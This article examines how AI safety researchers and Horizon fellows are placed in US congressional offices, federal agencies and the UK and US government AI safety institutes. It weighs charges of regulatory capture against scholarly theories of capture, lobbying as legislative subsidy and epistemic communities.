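# AI safety community members in legislatures and government AI safety institutes

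## What placement is, and why governments wanted outside AI experts

Placement is the practice of bringing specialists from outside government into the public offices that make or apply policy. In the United States, a charity often pays specialists a salary or stipend to work as fellows in a congressional office, a committee or a federal agency for a fixed term, usually a year or two, while the host office's staff direct their work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress run well-known programmes of this kind. Other specialists are employed directly by the government. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded a government AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models, and both institutes hired safety researchers, some of whom had worked for AI companies.

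Many of the people in these posts come from one intellectual community, and one grant-maker has funded much of its work. Critics call this capture, while defenders reply that governments cannot judge advanced AI without such people.

### The AI safety community and its main funder

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyber-attacks or systems that escape human control. It overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, traces the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save strangers abroad. The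 idea gained an organised following through GiveWell, which two finance professionals launched in 2007 to measure what charities achieve, and Giving What We Can, whose founders in 2009 asked people to donate at least a tenth of their income. EA took up AI later, through longtermism, the view that the survival of future generations is a moral priority, and through a neighbouring movement called rationalism. Rationalists gathered online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone.

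Many effective altruists now prioritize AI risk, but many others do not. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, while global health and development has for years received much more money.

The community also has close ties to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. EA donors helped finance Anthropic's start, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now keeps his distance from the movement, although AFP counts him as a key figure in its early days. His sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who works at Anthropic.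 EA has also influenced staff at OpenAI, particularly those who work on safety. An official with this background may therefore have friends or former colleagues at a company whose models the government wants to examine.

Most of the money behind the community's policy work comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). It was also the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and it incubated the Horizon fellowship.

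### How few AI experts enter government

Advocates of placement often say that less than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. The figure comes from the Computing Research Association's annual survey of doctoral departments in the United States and Canada, which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) republishes. Stanford HAI's *2023 State of AI in 14 Charts* (April 2023) put the share at "a scant 0.7%", little changed in half a decade. The next edition of the data, in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), put it at 0.76% for 2022 graduates.

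Subtracting the graduates who went into industry and academia from the total in Stanford HAI's chart leaves only three people who entered government in 2022. Only 182 of the 297 departments answered the survey, so the true number was probably higher, but how much higher is unknown. The figure also covers Canada and includes only first jobs, so it leaves out an engineer who joins an agency after five years at a company.

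It is also out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the government share at 1.96% for 2024. The same subtraction gives nine people, against 288 who went to industry and 145 who went to universities. With numbers this small, one graduate more or fewer moves the share by about a fifth of a percentage point, so the rise is weak evidence of a trend. A separate survey by NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, gives a similar figure. Its *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* reports that 2.4% of the computing doctorate recipients of 2024 with definite job plans were going into government and 63% into industry. For computer science alone, the government share was 1.8%. The best current figure is about 2%, which still supports the case for a shortage.

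Pay explains part of it. Fortune (2025) reported that hedge funds, long the richest employers of new PhDs in these fields, offered packages of $1 million or more to people fresh out of school, and that AI companies were now making huge offers to the same graduates. In 2023 Horizon paid most of its fellows a base salary of $105,000 and its junior fellows $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said this was nowhere near private-sector pay and that he did not want it to be, because a fellowship that paid too well would attract people unwilling to stay on for a government salary. A placed fellowship therefore does little to close the pay gap, but it gives people already prepared to earn less a way in, with training and introductions.

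Some obstacles have nothing to do with money. When CSET surveyed people with AI doctorates, 68% said they would consider a job with a large company and 31% a job in government. Respondents rated government below universities and companies on each of the factors they cared about most: room to grow, professional culture, technical challenge and ownership of their research. This finding supports creating institutes that do their own technical work, rather than only raising salaries. However, CSET had a stake in the question, since Open Philanthropy was its main funder and Zwetsloot led a team there on the AI workforce before he co-founded Horizon. The survey of departments and the federal doctorate survey have no such connection, so they are better evidence.

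Citizenship rules further limit whom the US government can hire. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, and the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that nearly half of those who earn AI-relevant PhDs at American institutions are not US citizens.

Few people outside AI companies learn first-hand how the most advanced systems work. Stanford HAI (2024) estimated that Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 to build its first transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and almost $200 million on computing for Gemini Ultra in 2023. Few universities can spend that much, and few of the people who gain experience at companies go back to teach. According to Stanford HAI, only 7% of new computing faculty in the United States and Canada came from industry in 2022, down from 13% in 2019. A government that wants someone with first-hand knowledge of a frontier model must recruit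 largely from the companies it wants to check on, or from the small circle of outside researchers who study the same models. This shortage is the best argument for placement, but it also makes placement look suspicious.

### The two institutes

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, researches safeguards and reports its findings to ministers.

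President Biden's administration established the American counterpart the same month under his executive order on AI and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, chose its leaders herself. She named five of them in April 2024, including the safety researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

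On 3 June 2025 her successor under President Trump, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its priorities changed. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. In autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second renaming changed only the vocabulary, since the order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the meaning that US law already gives to artificial intelligence.

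Under its current name, the US institute is still responsible for testing and standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Staff also assess foreign systems for hidden weaknesses and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST has announced earlier work that includes testing a model with the UK institute before its release, drafting guidelines, and evaluating models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

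Neither institute began with the power to require a test or block a model's release. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Garance Burke contrasts the US institute with the country's road-safety regulator, whose staff crash cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national standards. The US institute has worked from the start through voluntary agreements, under which companies share details of their models. The UK institute also began without statutory powers, and developers decided what access to give it. The US institute is also small, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press.

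An official at such a body can still affect policy by choosing which dangers to test for, wording guidelines or shaping the advice that reaches a minister. A fellow placed in Congress has similar influence over briefings and draft bills.

### Two charges of capture

Critics make two accusations about these people, often together. The first is that a network of believers steers officials towards speculative catastrophes and away from other business. The second is that frontier developers gain a commercial advantage through favourable rules or treatment from officials.

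The charge about ideas comes from opposite political directions. Some AI experts complained, The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted in 2023, that Open Philanthropy's network focused too much on long-term risks and too little on harms that people already suffer. The Trump administration and its allies object to regulation itself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, has called organisations with EA ties part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", AFP reports, and a White House memo attacked the movement in September 2026. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to the movement, alleges a premeditated campaign, citing shared funders, past employers, political donations and accounts on an EA web forum. Such links can show that people know one another and perhaps think alike, but not that this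 changed any official's decisions.

Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a polemic against Amodei's September 2026 call for slower AI development, makes a plain version of the commercial charge. It argues that outside monitors and government restrictions would bring compliance costs that small companies, unlike their large rivals, could not afford, and that this would lock in the large companies' lead.

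These accusations imply different behaviour. If ideology drives officials from the safety community, they should favour work on extreme risks over work on discrimination, privacy or fraud, and hold to strict rules even when developers object. If companies benefit instead, the same officials should soften rules that would cost frontier developers money, test their models leniently, or prefer requirements that only the largest firms can meet. Their position on a rule that safety researchers want and every frontier developer opposes would distinguish the two explanations. Support for a costly licensing scheme would not, because a sincere believer and a self-interested company could both favour it.

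In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes AI risk seriously, rejects the idea that warnings of catastrophe are a bid for regulatory capture. He writes that companies discourage their employees from speaking about the danger, and that some of the most worried have resigned in order to talk. This is evidence against the theory that the warnings are a marketing campaign. It is weaker evidence against the commercial charge, since a company can keep its staff quiet and still benefit from a rule that burdens its rivals, and it does not address the ideological charge.

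Zwetsloot responded to both accusations in his 2023 interview. On ideology, he said that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and host offices set the agenda, and refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. This addresses the suspicion that a funder gives orders, but not the suspicion that a programme selects people who already agree with the funder. On the companies, he said that former employees are sometimes quite critical of them because of what they saw there. That is plausible, but it can only be tested by how each person acts in office.

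Defenders of both fellowships and institutes rely on his larger argument. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that society cannot leave the control of important technologies to companies alone, but that government struggles to do its part because it lacks talent and "independent expertise". Officials who cannot interpret a safety test must take the developer's word for what it means, so an office without its own experts depends on company briefings. On this view, the absence of outside specialists benefits the companies. The figures on doctorates support the first half of the argument, that few experts enter government unaided. It is harder to establish that the available experts are independent, because they so often share a funder or a former employer with the people they are supposed to check.

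## How scholars define capture, and what would count as evidence of it

A shared funder or a former employer is a reason to suspect capture, but whether it amounts to capture depends on the definition, and scholars' definitions differ widely. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), uses the term for any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that standard, almost any fellow with an outside funder would count, and so would a successful campaign by a children's charity. The essay *Regulatory Capture* defines capture far more narrowly. It classes bribes, threats and promises of a later job as corruption instead, and it rejects the idea that a captured regulator simply carries out an interest group's orders.

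### Regulation that an industry acquires

Much of the modern debate goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but scholars now treat it as the central text on the subject.

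Stigler began from the state's power to coerce. An industry can use that power to obtain cash, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products (butter producers want to suppress margarine) or fix prices. He thought a politically strong industry would usually prefer barriers to entry over cash, because new firms would arrive to share any subsidy. In his example, American oil refiners had import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Voters put up with such schemes because each of them loses little and would have to spend time finding out about it. The industry gains enough to offer votes and resources in return for political support. The resources Stigler listed include contributed services, which could include a free member of staff.

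Under this theory, frontier developers would pay for fellows, directly or through others, and the fellows would produce rules that keep rivals out, such as a licence requirement for training large AI models. A researcher recruited from a developer would do the company favours in return for a later reward, such as a well-paid job after government, much as Stigler suspected that businesses repaid legislators by sending work to their law firms. The theory could also cover charities, which have no product to protect, because Stigler allowed that any "group of like-minded people" might use the state for its purposes.

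His evidence came partly from the limits American states set on truck weight in the early 1930s. The limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the theory, but it is a correlation, and good roads are also a legitimate reason to allow heavy trucks. Stronger evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. His statistics on occupational licensing were weaker, and he said himself that they were not robust. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming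 as the article's first weakness and gives the words "as a rule" in its most famous sentence as the main example.

### What a claim of capture has to show

Stigler inferred the causes of regulation from its results, writing in a later note that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will almost always find some. If a licensing law helped OpenAI, that alone would not show that OpenAI had obtained the law. The gain might come from coincidence or error, or be a by-product of a rule that serves the public.

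They define regulatory capture as the process or result by which regulation moves, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest.
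3. Show that the special interest meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss do not settle how to measure the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one way, which is to check whether policy departs from the purpose of the statutes Congress has passed. This test is less useful for the two AI institutes, which began without statutory powers.

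Some scholars argue that evidence of motive is not enough to prove capture. If neighbours heard a father and son quarrel days before the father's murder, the police would have a suspect but no grounds for a conviction. These scholars make the same complaint about the use of a famous letter from 1892, in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it records only a prediction by someone with a stake in the outcome. A grant proposal that promises influence in Washington is similarly limited evidence.

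The definition refers to industry, but a footnote extends it to other groups, including activists who value safety more than the public does. A foundation devoted to AI risk could therefore capture policy in this sense without profiting from it. Other groups outside the AI industry could do so too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, health care, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose economic interests AI threatens and who would also put pressure on a central AI regulator.

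Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture that builds barriers against competitors, which worried Stigler, from "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. A licence that only the largest developers can afford would be an example of the first kind, and a government tester's leniency toward a former employer would be an example of the second. Both kinds come in degrees. If capture is weak, the regulation still does more good than harm, and tighter conflict-of-interest rules make more sense than closing the agency.

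Their standard is very hard to meet. They think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines off America's main routes for decades, comes closest, but even there they find proof of industry intent and action elusive. They admit that their standard may miss real capture, so failure to meet it is only weak evidence that no capture occurred.

### Influence without payment

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) asked why American bank regulators sided with the banks so consistently before the crash of 2007–2009. His explanation was cultural capture, a kind of influence that works through identity, status and relationships and needs neither a bribe nor a job offer. He conceded that he could not prove capture in the strict sense, because there were respectable economic arguments for deregulation at the time. But there were also respectable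 arguments against it, and the regulators kept favoring deregulation.

He supports each mechanism with experiments. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though platoons had been assigned at random. In another study, researchers labeled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when fast colleagues could see them from behind, but only if they often shared shifts. The mechanisms can also operate separately. For example, an official may firmly identify as a civil servant and still see a bank's lawyer every week because their children attend the same school.

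A researcher who moves from a frontier developer to a government institute is open to all three. The former colleagues are friends, they work on the most admired systems in the field, and they may well be the people the institute asks for access to a model. Such a researcher would probably believe a developer's account of its own safeguards more readily than the same account from a stranger. Kwak thought the effect would be greatest on complex questions that an agency has little capacity to study for itself, and questions about frontier AI fit that description.

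Regulators can also be drawn towards groups other than industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency's recruits tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment, and they deal with well-organised environmental groups as well as companies. Some critics say environmentalists have captured the agency. A researcher who joined an AI institute out of fear of catastrophe may have more in common with those recruits than with a bank examiner.

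Cultural capture is hard to prove. The experimenters could assign people to groups at random, but nobody can randomly assign a regulator's friends. Kwak accepts that in most cases no one will be able to show that cultural capture decided the outcome, but says that a government that ignored it for that reason would protect itself only against bribery. Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same test as other kinds, requiring that the people who benefit deliberately set out to shape the official's outlook and that the public lost by it. Kwak's argument is a good reason for precautions, such as a second reviewer with no ties to the company, but it does not justify concluding that any particular official has been captured.

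### Help for people who already agree

Both kinds of capture influence an official's choices, through either reward or outlook. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the observation that lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. This fits badly with both kinds of capture, because someone who wanted to buy or change votes would go to the undecided. Contributions are also oddly small. By one estimate, farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill with an extra $180 in contributions.

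Their explanation is that legislators lack the time to act fully on the convictions they already hold. Influencing policy takes work, and a legislator has limited staff and cares about several issues, some more than others. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and can supply research, draft text and news of what other legislators intend, which lets an allied legislator do more of what they already wanted to do.

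The model is ordinary consumer theory. Suppose an office has *E* hours of staff time to divide between progress on AI, *A*, and progress on everything else, *O*, so that *A* + *O* = *E*. An unconditional gift of *g* hours changes this to *A* + *O* = *E* + *g*. If the office had 100 hours and spent 20 of them on AI, a gift of 50 hours would raise its AI work only to 30 hours, because Hall and Deardorff assume that the office keeps its preferred proportions as its resources grow. The other 40 hours go to other issues. Lobbyists can avoid much of this diversion if their help works like a matching grant. The constraint becomes *A*/2 + *O* = *E* if the outsider adds one hour for each hour the office spends on AI. Twenty office hours then yield 40 hours of AI work, and the office may move more of its own staff onto AI because each hour they spend on it produces more.

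A placed fellow has some features of both. The host office directs the work and could assign the fellow to anything, but an AI specialist is most useful on AI and needs colleagues' time to advance a bill. The model implies that fellows will be concentrated in offices already interested in AI, and that funders will most value placements with committee leaders, who get more done with the same effort. Offices with fellows should produce more AI bills and hearings and delay some lower-priority work, while the legislator's opinions stay the same. A rise in AI bills after a fellow arrives would therefore not be evidence that the fellow had changed anyone's mind.

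This account fits a researcher employed by an institute less well, because a public salary isn't an outside gift. It fits better when a developer lends the institute engineers or gives it free access to models, because that help makes some tests easier to run but not others.

The model relies on the assumption that legislators know what the helpers want. Hall and Deardorff think legislators can usually find this out easily, because lobby groups publish their positions. The assumption fails when a host office does not know who ultimately funds its fellow or what the funder hopes for. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019) models policymakers who deliberately induce such help themselves, as an office might if it had a bill planned and nobody to write it. Hall and Miler apply the theory to oversight, where groups subsidise legislators who want to challenge an agency's actions. A fellow could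 help a senator question the US institute in the same way.

The subsidy can still do harm, because Congress has far more aims than staff, and whoever pays for staff helps decide which aims get attention. The complaint that the AI safety community crowds out work on present harms fits this model better than Stigler's, since a bill on algorithmic discrimination can stall for lack of staff attention without any legislator changing their mind.

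### Experts who share a diagnosis

The political scientist Peter Haas gave a more sympathetic account of expert influence in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field who share values, beliefs about what causes problems in that field, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Governments turn to such communities when officials cannot predict the results of their choices, and members who then take government posts can make the community's influence last. In the same journal issue, Emanuel Adler described how American strategists brought the idea of nuclear arms control into government and then into the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

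The AI safety community shares a diagnosis and a policy aim, so it fits much of this description. Its members' claim to recognised expertise is more contested. Many are accomplished in machine learning, but other specialists in the field reject their forecasts of catastrophe.

If Haas is right, recruited researchers bring their diagnosis into government without needing instructions from anyone. Their influence would show in which dangers an institute tests for and which results it considers worrying. The British and American institutes would drift towards similar methods because their staff think alike. Haas also expected members of an epistemic community, unlike members of an interest group, to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. A useful check is whether safety researchers in office recommend less when test results are reassuring.

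Haas argued that to prove a community's influence, an investigator should identify its members, establish what they believe, trace what they did, find plausible alternatives that their influence closed off, and look for other explanations. A diagram of who knows whom is only a start. Such influence is not a fault in itself, since the scientists who warned about the ozone layer also had it. People who think the AI safety community is right about the danger will see good advice where its critics see capture, and evidence about networks will not settle that disagreement.

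### What interviews about AI policy can show

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande applied these theories to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked 17 experts on AI policy which outcomes would amount to capture in the United States, which industry actors were influencing policy, and how. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a means of influence, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information that reaches policymakers. Cultural capture through status and media capture came up in seven interviews each. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others, and less about Stigler's barriers to competitors.

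The numbers show how many interviews each channel came up in, not how often companies use it or how well it works, and 17 people cannot represent everyone in the field. The study can show later researchers where to look. It concerned companies, so it offers no direct evidence about charities that pay for fellows. Wei and his colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and independent sources of funding as remedies for industry influence, and supporters of placement would say they provide both.

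Work published since then has mostly added arguments about why AI policy is vulnerable to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* makes the familiar point that officials rely on companies for expertise, and cites a 2025 article by Thomas Metcalf, who points to fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use "AI safety" itself to fend off oversight. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) draws on Wei and his colleagues and examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators. Researchers can compare these written comments with the final rule, but the comments reveal little about what a fellow does inside an office.

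### Four tests

Taken together, the theories suggest four questions to ask about any placed fellow or recruited researcher:

1. Did someone with a stake in the outcome choose or pay this person?
2. Did the person handle matters that touch that stake?
3. Did a decision change as a result?
4. Did the change go against a public interest that one can state independently of the accusation?

In a hypothetical case, a foundation concerned with catastrophic AI risk pays for a fellow to spend a year in a senator's office. The fellow drafts a clause that would require a government licence to train any AI model above a certain size, and the senator puts it in a bill.

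The foundation paid for the fellow and has a stake, although the stake is a policy aim and not a profit. If its main donor also owned shares in a frontier developer that could easily afford the licence, there would be a financial stake too. But if a separate organisation selected the candidates and the senator's staff chose among them, the foundation had less control than the payment suggests. And if the foundation had no view on licensing, the accusation fails, because the clause reflects the opinions of the person who drafted it.

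In this example, the fellow worked on the issue that the clause addresses. If the fellow had instead spent the year on rural broadband while a permanent aide wrote the clause, the foundation's money would not explain anything about the clause. A published list of foundation-funded Senate fellows would be the same in either case.

It is much harder to establish whether a decision changed. If the senator had called for licensing in a speech before the fellow arrived, the fellow supplied labour, as Hall and Deardorff would expect, and may only have helped the clause come sooner or be better written. To show a larger effect, a researcher would want dated drafts, the senator's earlier statements, and the record of similar senators who had no fellow. The bill's fate also matters, because a clause that never leaves committee changes no law, though it may reappear in the next bill.

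Even if the senator did change position, the change could be an improvement. A licence might stop a dangerous model but also shut out small companies. A critic needs a standard that does not assume the answer, such as whether compulsory testing would have given the same protection with less harm to competition. If it would have, and the fellow knew this but left the option out of the briefing, the charge of capture becomes serious. If there was no better option, the foundation got what it wanted and the public gained, which is how successful advocacy is supposed to work. Even a case that met all four conditions would involve only a single clause, and the definition in Carpenter and Moss requires a consistent or repeated pattern.

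The strongest objection is that these questions test for influence in the wrong place. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that power also works by keeping issues from coming up for decision. If a fellow's briefings lead an office to associate AI policy with biological weapons and runaway systems, a proposal on workplace surveillance may never reach the senator, even though no draft or vote has changed. Most of Wei's interviewees also named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, so the four tests may miss the most common form.

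The objection is correct about any single office, but comparing offices can recover some of the missing evidence. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. The company had hardly needed to lobby, but the comparison made Gary's inaction visible. For AI, researchers could compare offices that received a fellow with offices that applied but did not receive one, and count hearings and bills on every technology subject, including those the fellow ignored. Studies of congressional staff attempt similar comparisons. Setting an agenda is also a kind of decision, since people choose the hearing topics and the dangers an institute will test for.

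Comparison has limits because an office that seeks out an AI fellow may have been about to take up the subject anyway, and there is no second UK institute to compare with the existing one. A critic who believes that the institute's staff have narrowed its agenda can still compare the dangers it tests for with what ministers originally asked it to do, and identify the work it has not done.

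## How the congressional and agency fellowships work

The donors who finance the programme, Horizon's staff, the fellow and the host office all make choices before a Horizon fellow starts work in a government office. Critics worry mostly about the donors. Donors' influence depends on who makes each decision and on the rules for people who work in government while paid by an outside organisation. Those rules differ between federal agencies, the Senate and the House of Representatives.

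### From application to exit

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort. Applications are due by 30 August 2026. An applicant with a doctorate in machine learning and no political experience would qualify for the middle of three levels and choose between the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Junior fellows typically have no doctorate and less than three years of full-time work experience, and they can go only to think tanks. Senior fellows, a level new this year, typically have at least 12 years' experience and may advise senior officials.

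Horizon selects people through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and plans to make most offers by the end of November. The published procedure gives donors no role. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told the podcast host Jordan Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that the programme tries to select for ambition and a wish to serve the public, and that it takes lawyers as well as machine-learning specialists. Horizon maintains that it does not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

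A programme can still attract like-minded people without screening for them. A notice for Horizon's 2025 cohort, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, appeared on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, where many readers worry about AI catastrophe. University careers offices also circulate Horizon's calls, so the applicant pool extends beyond the forum's readers. The notices are evidence only of who heard about the fellowship, so finding out whether selection favours one outlook would require comparing the views of successful and unsuccessful applicants.

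From January to March, our applicant keeps her job while taking a remote, part-time course that Horizon designs. She learns how the federal government works and practises writing memos and analysing policy. The course ends with a weekend in Washington, where the cohort meets dozens of technology policy experts. If fellows pick up a shared idea of which AI problems are urgent, the course is a likely place for that to happen, even without instructions from a donor.

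In April and May, a Horizon fellow looks for a host office. She decides which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on her applications and prepares her for interviews. Horizon reports that most fellows receive several offers and that nearly all find a place. Horizon pays the salary, so an office has little to lose by accepting a fellow, which makes the high placement rate less impressive. Still, offices can turn down candidates whose views they dislike, and fellows with several offers can choose among them. This mutual choice probably sends AI specialists to offices that already care about AI, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying predicts.

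Fellows usually start in the summer. Horizon pays a fellow $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development, so each fellow costs about $150,000 a year before overheads. Junior fellows instead receive a base salary of $78,000, and senior fellows receive at least $190,000, which is more than the $174,000 that most members of Congress earn.

The standard salary has risen by almost a quarter since 2023, when it was $105,000. Horizon pays more in a separate programme for experienced specialists who can quickly start work on AI security in executive branch offices. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000 for fellows and starting at $250,000 for senior fellows. These salaries weaken Zwetsloot's 2023 argument that modest pay keeps out people who would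 not stay on for a government salary, because a senior fellow who moves to a permanent government post will usually take a large pay cut.

Under Horizon's call, the host alone supervises and directs the work. The Washington Examiner quotes Horizon's profiles of two fellows, which give an idea of the duties. One fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, studied whether the controls could reduce risks from AI combined with biology. Many people in the AI safety community favour export controls on advanced chips, but so do many national security officials with no connection to it. The profiles show that fellows work on matters that interest their funders, but not who thought of the assignments.

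The appointment lasts 12 months and may be renewed for a second term, sometimes with a change of host. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* profiles a biosecurity graduate who planned to begin at a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks, and then move to the executive branch. Both fellows who worked on export controls received offers to continue in government. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time roles in "policy and government", which includes jobs outside government.

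These exits are the programme's main purpose. A Horizon job advert, MisuJob's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator & Fellowship*, describes the core goal of the fellowship and a sister programme as maximising the number of career moves into technology policy. A donor who pays for one year may therefore help start a much longer career. Once the government pays the salary, the donor loses any financial hold over the person, though friendships and convictions can last.

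Donors most clearly influence the programme's size and shape. They can pay for more or fewer fellows, favour AI and biotechnology over other subjects, and fund a quick route into the executive branch. Under the published terms, they cannot choose individual fellows, pick their offices or set their tasks. They may still have some indirect influence, because a fellow who hopes to work later at a think tank they fund has a reason not to offend them. A fellow who hopes to work for a frontier developer has a similar reason not to offend that company, and neither motive would be visible in the programme's rules.

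### Who pays, and how many people they have placed

Before Horizon existed, Open Philanthropy ran its own Technology Policy Fellowship. The first class of 15 fellows started work in the summer of 2022, ten on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive branch agencies and only two to Congress. Max Katz, a computational astrophysicist who had worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA, joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and Julia Pan joined a Senate Commerce subcommittee on space and science.

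The fellows' biographies offer limited evidence on the claim that the funder sends out believers. Three of the 15 had worked at research centres closely tied to the study of catastrophic risk: Di Cooke at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, Hadrien Pouget at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Jassi Pannu at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Others had very different backgrounds. Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness and went to a civil liberties group to work on equity in public technology, and Krystal Jackson had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau. Past jobs are a rough guide to belief, because a fellow who had never worked at a risk centre might still share its outlook. But the fellows do not all seem to come from the AI safety community, and some had worked on the present harms that critics say the network neglects.

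Open Philanthropy then incubated Horizon, which kept the same three tracks. The Washington Examiner reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed funding and that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Both sums come from the couple's fortune, and they may overlap because Good Ventures often pays for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. They can't be reliably added together without the grant records.

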